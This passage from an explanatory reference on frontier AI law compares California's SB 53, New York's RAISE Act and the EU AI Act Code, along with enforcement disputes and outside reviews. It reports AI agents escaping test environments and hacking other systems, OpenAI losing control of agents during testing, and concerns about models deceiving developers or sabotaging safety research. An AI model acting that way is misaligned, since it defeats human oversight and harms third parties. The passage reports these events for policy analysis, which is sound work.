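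That wording would have covered doubtful cases, because a risk can be unreasonable before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. The cost formula earlier in this reference also covers them, because it uses the probability that the model is over the threshold. But the law specified no probability, and a developer would have learned what "unreasonable" meant only when a court decided a case.

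When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them on 27 March 2026.

The amended law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), drops the ban and copies most of California's text. As in California, developers set their own thresholds, may rewrite their frameworks if they publish reasons within 30 days, and get no instructions for undetermined models. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. New York goes further than California by requiring developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and by letting a new office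 in the Department of Financial Services write further rules on reporting and publication.

### The European Union: the developer's criteria, with conditions

The EU's AI Act applies directly to companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the central duty to evaluate these models and "assess and mitigate" risks on a European scale. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but under *Article 55* a company that relies on neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

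Signatories must define risk tiers, justify them, and describe the safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. Neither American law requires this estimate.

The Code comes closest to the rule under which Anthropic designated Claude Opus 4. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must determine whether the model's risks are acceptable. If the risks "are not determined to be acceptable", the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again, so a model whose risks remain undetermined also needs more work before release. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment.

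However, the signatory writes the criteria for what is acceptable. It could accept a one-in-ten chance that a model is over a tier as long as its filters work well, and so make the required determination without resolving the doubt. The Code makes this harder by requiring signatories to have a "state-of-the-art" framework and to give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy. Signatories may change their frameworks, but must send the office each update within five business days and explain it in a changelog. They must also review at least once a year whether the framework is adequate and whether they have followed it.

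If a company breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, *Article 101* allows the European Commission to fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer have thresholds? | Must describe how it sets its own | Same | Code signatories set and justify their own risk tiers |
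| Who bears the doubt? | No rule | No rule | Mostly the developer, judged by its own criteria |
| May it rewrite its framework? | Yes, with reasons within 30 days | Same | Yes, but the framework must stay state-of-the-art |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August |

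The laws' penalties differ far more than their duties. In the first example of the two-company game, the penalty f had to exceed twice the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards cost $50 million, f would have to exceed $100 million, which is more than a hundred maximum fines under SB 53. But the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for one infringement.

### Federal attempts to override the states

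In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that aimed to take AI regulation away from the states. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports. An executive order can direct federal agencies to challenge state laws in court, but only Congress or a court can override SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and neither is known to have done so. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, checked on 24 October 2026, still gives 1 January 2027 as the starting date for New York's law.

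By their own terms, both state laws allow federal rules to replace some of their requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and each state can let developers meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. A weaker federal law that preempted the state laws would remove the duty to follow a published framework, which is the main thing SB 53 adds to a voluntary precaution.

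### Holding a company to its own words

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require a developer to follow a safety framework that it writes itself. The first version of the RAISE Act set the standard in the law itself. The EU Code falls in between, because the developer writes the framework but officials can judge whether it is good enough.

Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each estimates a 10 percent chance that its model has reached a biological capability threshold. Company A's framework requires safeguards unless that chance is below 2.5 percent. Company B's framework requires them only if an internal panel determines that the model has reached the threshold, and the panel does not. Both companies release their models without safeguards. The public faces the same danger from each, but only Company A has broken SB 53, because only it failed to follow its own framework.

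Company A could have avoided the breach without making anything safer. It could have adopted Company B's wording before the release and published a justification, perhaps that its old rule was too hard to apply.

A careful lawyer might therefore advise a company not to make Company A's promise. The law firm Davis Polk tells clients that the duty to follow a published framework creates "an additional source of compliance risk". Larger fines would give companies more reason to keep strict promises, but also more reason to make vague ones instead, unless the law sets a minimum for what a promise must contain.

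It is hard to tell whether this has happened yet. Anthropic dropped its duty to treat undetermined models as over a threshold less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as the reason. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI published a similar document, its Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. With two documents, a company can keep ambitious goals in its voluntary policy and put only what it is sure of achieving in the legal one.

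The separation may not protect the company completely. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and a voluntary policy could contain such statements. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, which would probably cover an honest but mistaken claim that a model was below a threshold.

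### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, treating it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group argued that the framework also required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place.

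OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. According to that report, the extra safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

OpenAI said that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies and its experts' judgment. The Midas Project replied that the company could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier, weaker model already led rankings for completing tasks independently. Although OpenAI had chosen caution when it was unsure about hacking, it chose release despite its doubt about autonomy. SB 53 has no rule for judging that decision to release, so the outcome in court would depend on how the court interpreted OpenAI's framework.

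Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. If a company can decide what its framework means in the same document that announces the release, it can avoid a commitment without amending the framework. A court could reject such a late clarification, but none has ruled on the question. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no outcome is publicly known.

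The Midas Project made a further accusation in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework commits it to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no such tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It also said that its Preparedness Framework, under which it had assessed both models, remained the foundation of its approach.

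This complaint is easier to check because it concerns whether OpenAI published something rather than what a model can do. California's law doesn't require risk tiers, but OpenAI included them in the document it uses for both that law and Europe's Code, which does require them. Doing so may have made the tiers enforceable in California.

### California's lawsuit and the Commission's plans

The state did sue OpenAI, but over a different matter and apparently mainly under older laws. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. OpenAI has since asked the state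 to extend the law to models in training or evaluation.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the suit on 15 November in his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The caption of the office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material.

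No court has ruled on these allegations. If the suit succeeds, a company could be liable under general law over a safety promise even if SB 53 does not cover the conduct. Bonta is also seeking an injunction, which, unlike a fine, could require the company to make changes. But the suit followed an actual attack, so it does not suggest that the state would act against a company that only released an undetermined model without safeguards.

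Europe may soon have a comparable case. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such tests. The Code applies to development before a model goes on the market, which suggests the act does too, but the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the act's scope. The reported investigations are about containing models during tests, so they may not show how the Commission would treat a disputed threshold.

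### What METR could and could not confirm

An outside reviewer can examine a company's judgment before anything goes wrong. On 20 October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that this claim was correct.

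METR based that conclusion mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. In this reference's terms, METR thought the risk was probably low but did not think Anthropic had ruled it out.

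The agreement was based on the July models' limited capability, a reason that stops applying as models improve. If it had been based on good safeguards, the same safeguards might also have protected against the models' successors. By November, METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR also saw examples that were missing from the public version of the report, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even if every redaction was justified, someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

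### Reviewers inside the companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Amodei writes that a White House accord has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

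OpenAI followed in mid-November, reaching agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements could fix some of the problems described in earlier sections. An embedded reviewer might have noticed that Anthropic's weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' chats, or could have reported whether Anthropic's controls met the old insider standard before the company changed its wording.

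METR has less power than bank examiners, however. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and Anthropic does not have to follow its advice. A reviewer that wants to be invited back may also soften its criticism, though METR's October review was critical. METR now has staff at, or agreements with, both companies, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about both.

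The scope and timing of a review matter as much as redactions. If a review agreement does not cover biology, the reviewer cannot say whether a biological designation was justified. A delay of a few weeks could mean that a critical report comes out after the model it covers has been released.

### Proposals for binding rules

Companies have also proposed stricter laws. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework covering biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. It would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and each year either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for all four dangers, publish a risk report every six months and engage an independent evaluator. Penalties would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue.

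Anthropic also sets out how a government agency could block dangerous models. The agency could act if a developer had not completed its reports or outside evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, was not independent, or had too little time or access. It could also act if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Remedies would include fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the violation and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

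Under this proposal, a developer could not benefit from avoiding tests, because missing or rushed evaluations would be violations. But if a thorough evaluation were inconclusive, and neither the developer nor the evaluator found a significant risk, the agency would have no grounds to act. One of Anthropic's suggested protections against government overreach would also stop the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. The developer would therefore have to test its model, but would not bear the full burden of proving it safe.

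Outside review could be much less reliable if companies chose their own evaluators. Suppose each of four evaluators has an independent 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A company that could consult all four and use the most favourable report would get a dangerous model cleared 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Assigning one evaluator at random would keep the figure at 30 percent. Anthropic recognises this danger and suggests assigning highly rated evaluators at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

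A federal bill takes a different approach to weak frameworks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in a text dated 22 July, provides for licensed outside bodies to assess whether a very large developer's framework is adequate. Company B in the earlier example could then fail an assessment even though it had followed its own rule. The result would depend on whether a rule that ignores doubtful cases counted as adequate.

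In his 30 November essay, Amodei outlines a five-part law. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also limit speed to keep AI from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. The two parts on speed go beyond Anthropic's June proposal. Because they would bind Anthropic's rivals too, they also address the problem Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping its implied promise to pause.

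A legal limit on the speed of AI progress would still need a rule for uncertain measurements. Suppose the law forbade progress at more than twice the earlier rate. METR estimated Anthropic's rate in October at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. A regulator with those figures could not have told whether Anthropic was under the limit.

### Objections to fixing thresholds in law

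A threshold written into a statute could be wrong from the start or soon become outdated. Anthropic redefined its automated-research threshold three times in 2026, and a legislature that had copied the February version would have enacted wording that Anthropic found ambiguous within six weeks. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Even simple computing thresholds may become outdated. SB 53 does not cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, however dangerous it is, and the computing needed for a given ability may fall. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but it cannot make them itself.

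Others doubt that governments could apply strict rules yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations listed in OpenAI's policy blueprint are actually a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. If a law required evaluations before anyone had agreed how to run them, companies could comply by using weak tests. Anthropic concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not exist.

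Laws could also give officials too much power. An agency that could block any model it considered risky might favour some companies or punish others for unrelated reasons. To prevent this, Anthropic has proposed requiring the agency to go to court and to treat models of equal capability alike. But a court case may take too long when a release is days away.

These objections apply more strongly to a fixed number than to a fixed default. The statute could require only that a developer apply the safeguards until it or an assigned evaluator has ruled the capability out, and let an agency update the thresholds and required tests. This would bring back the rule that Anthropic followed for Opus 4 and apply it to every large developer, so none would lose business to a covered rival by obeying it. The rule's main weakness would also return, because with the biological tests available in 2026, almost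 every frontier model would fall under the default and might stay there. The law would therefore need review dates and a stated standard of evidence for lifting a designation.
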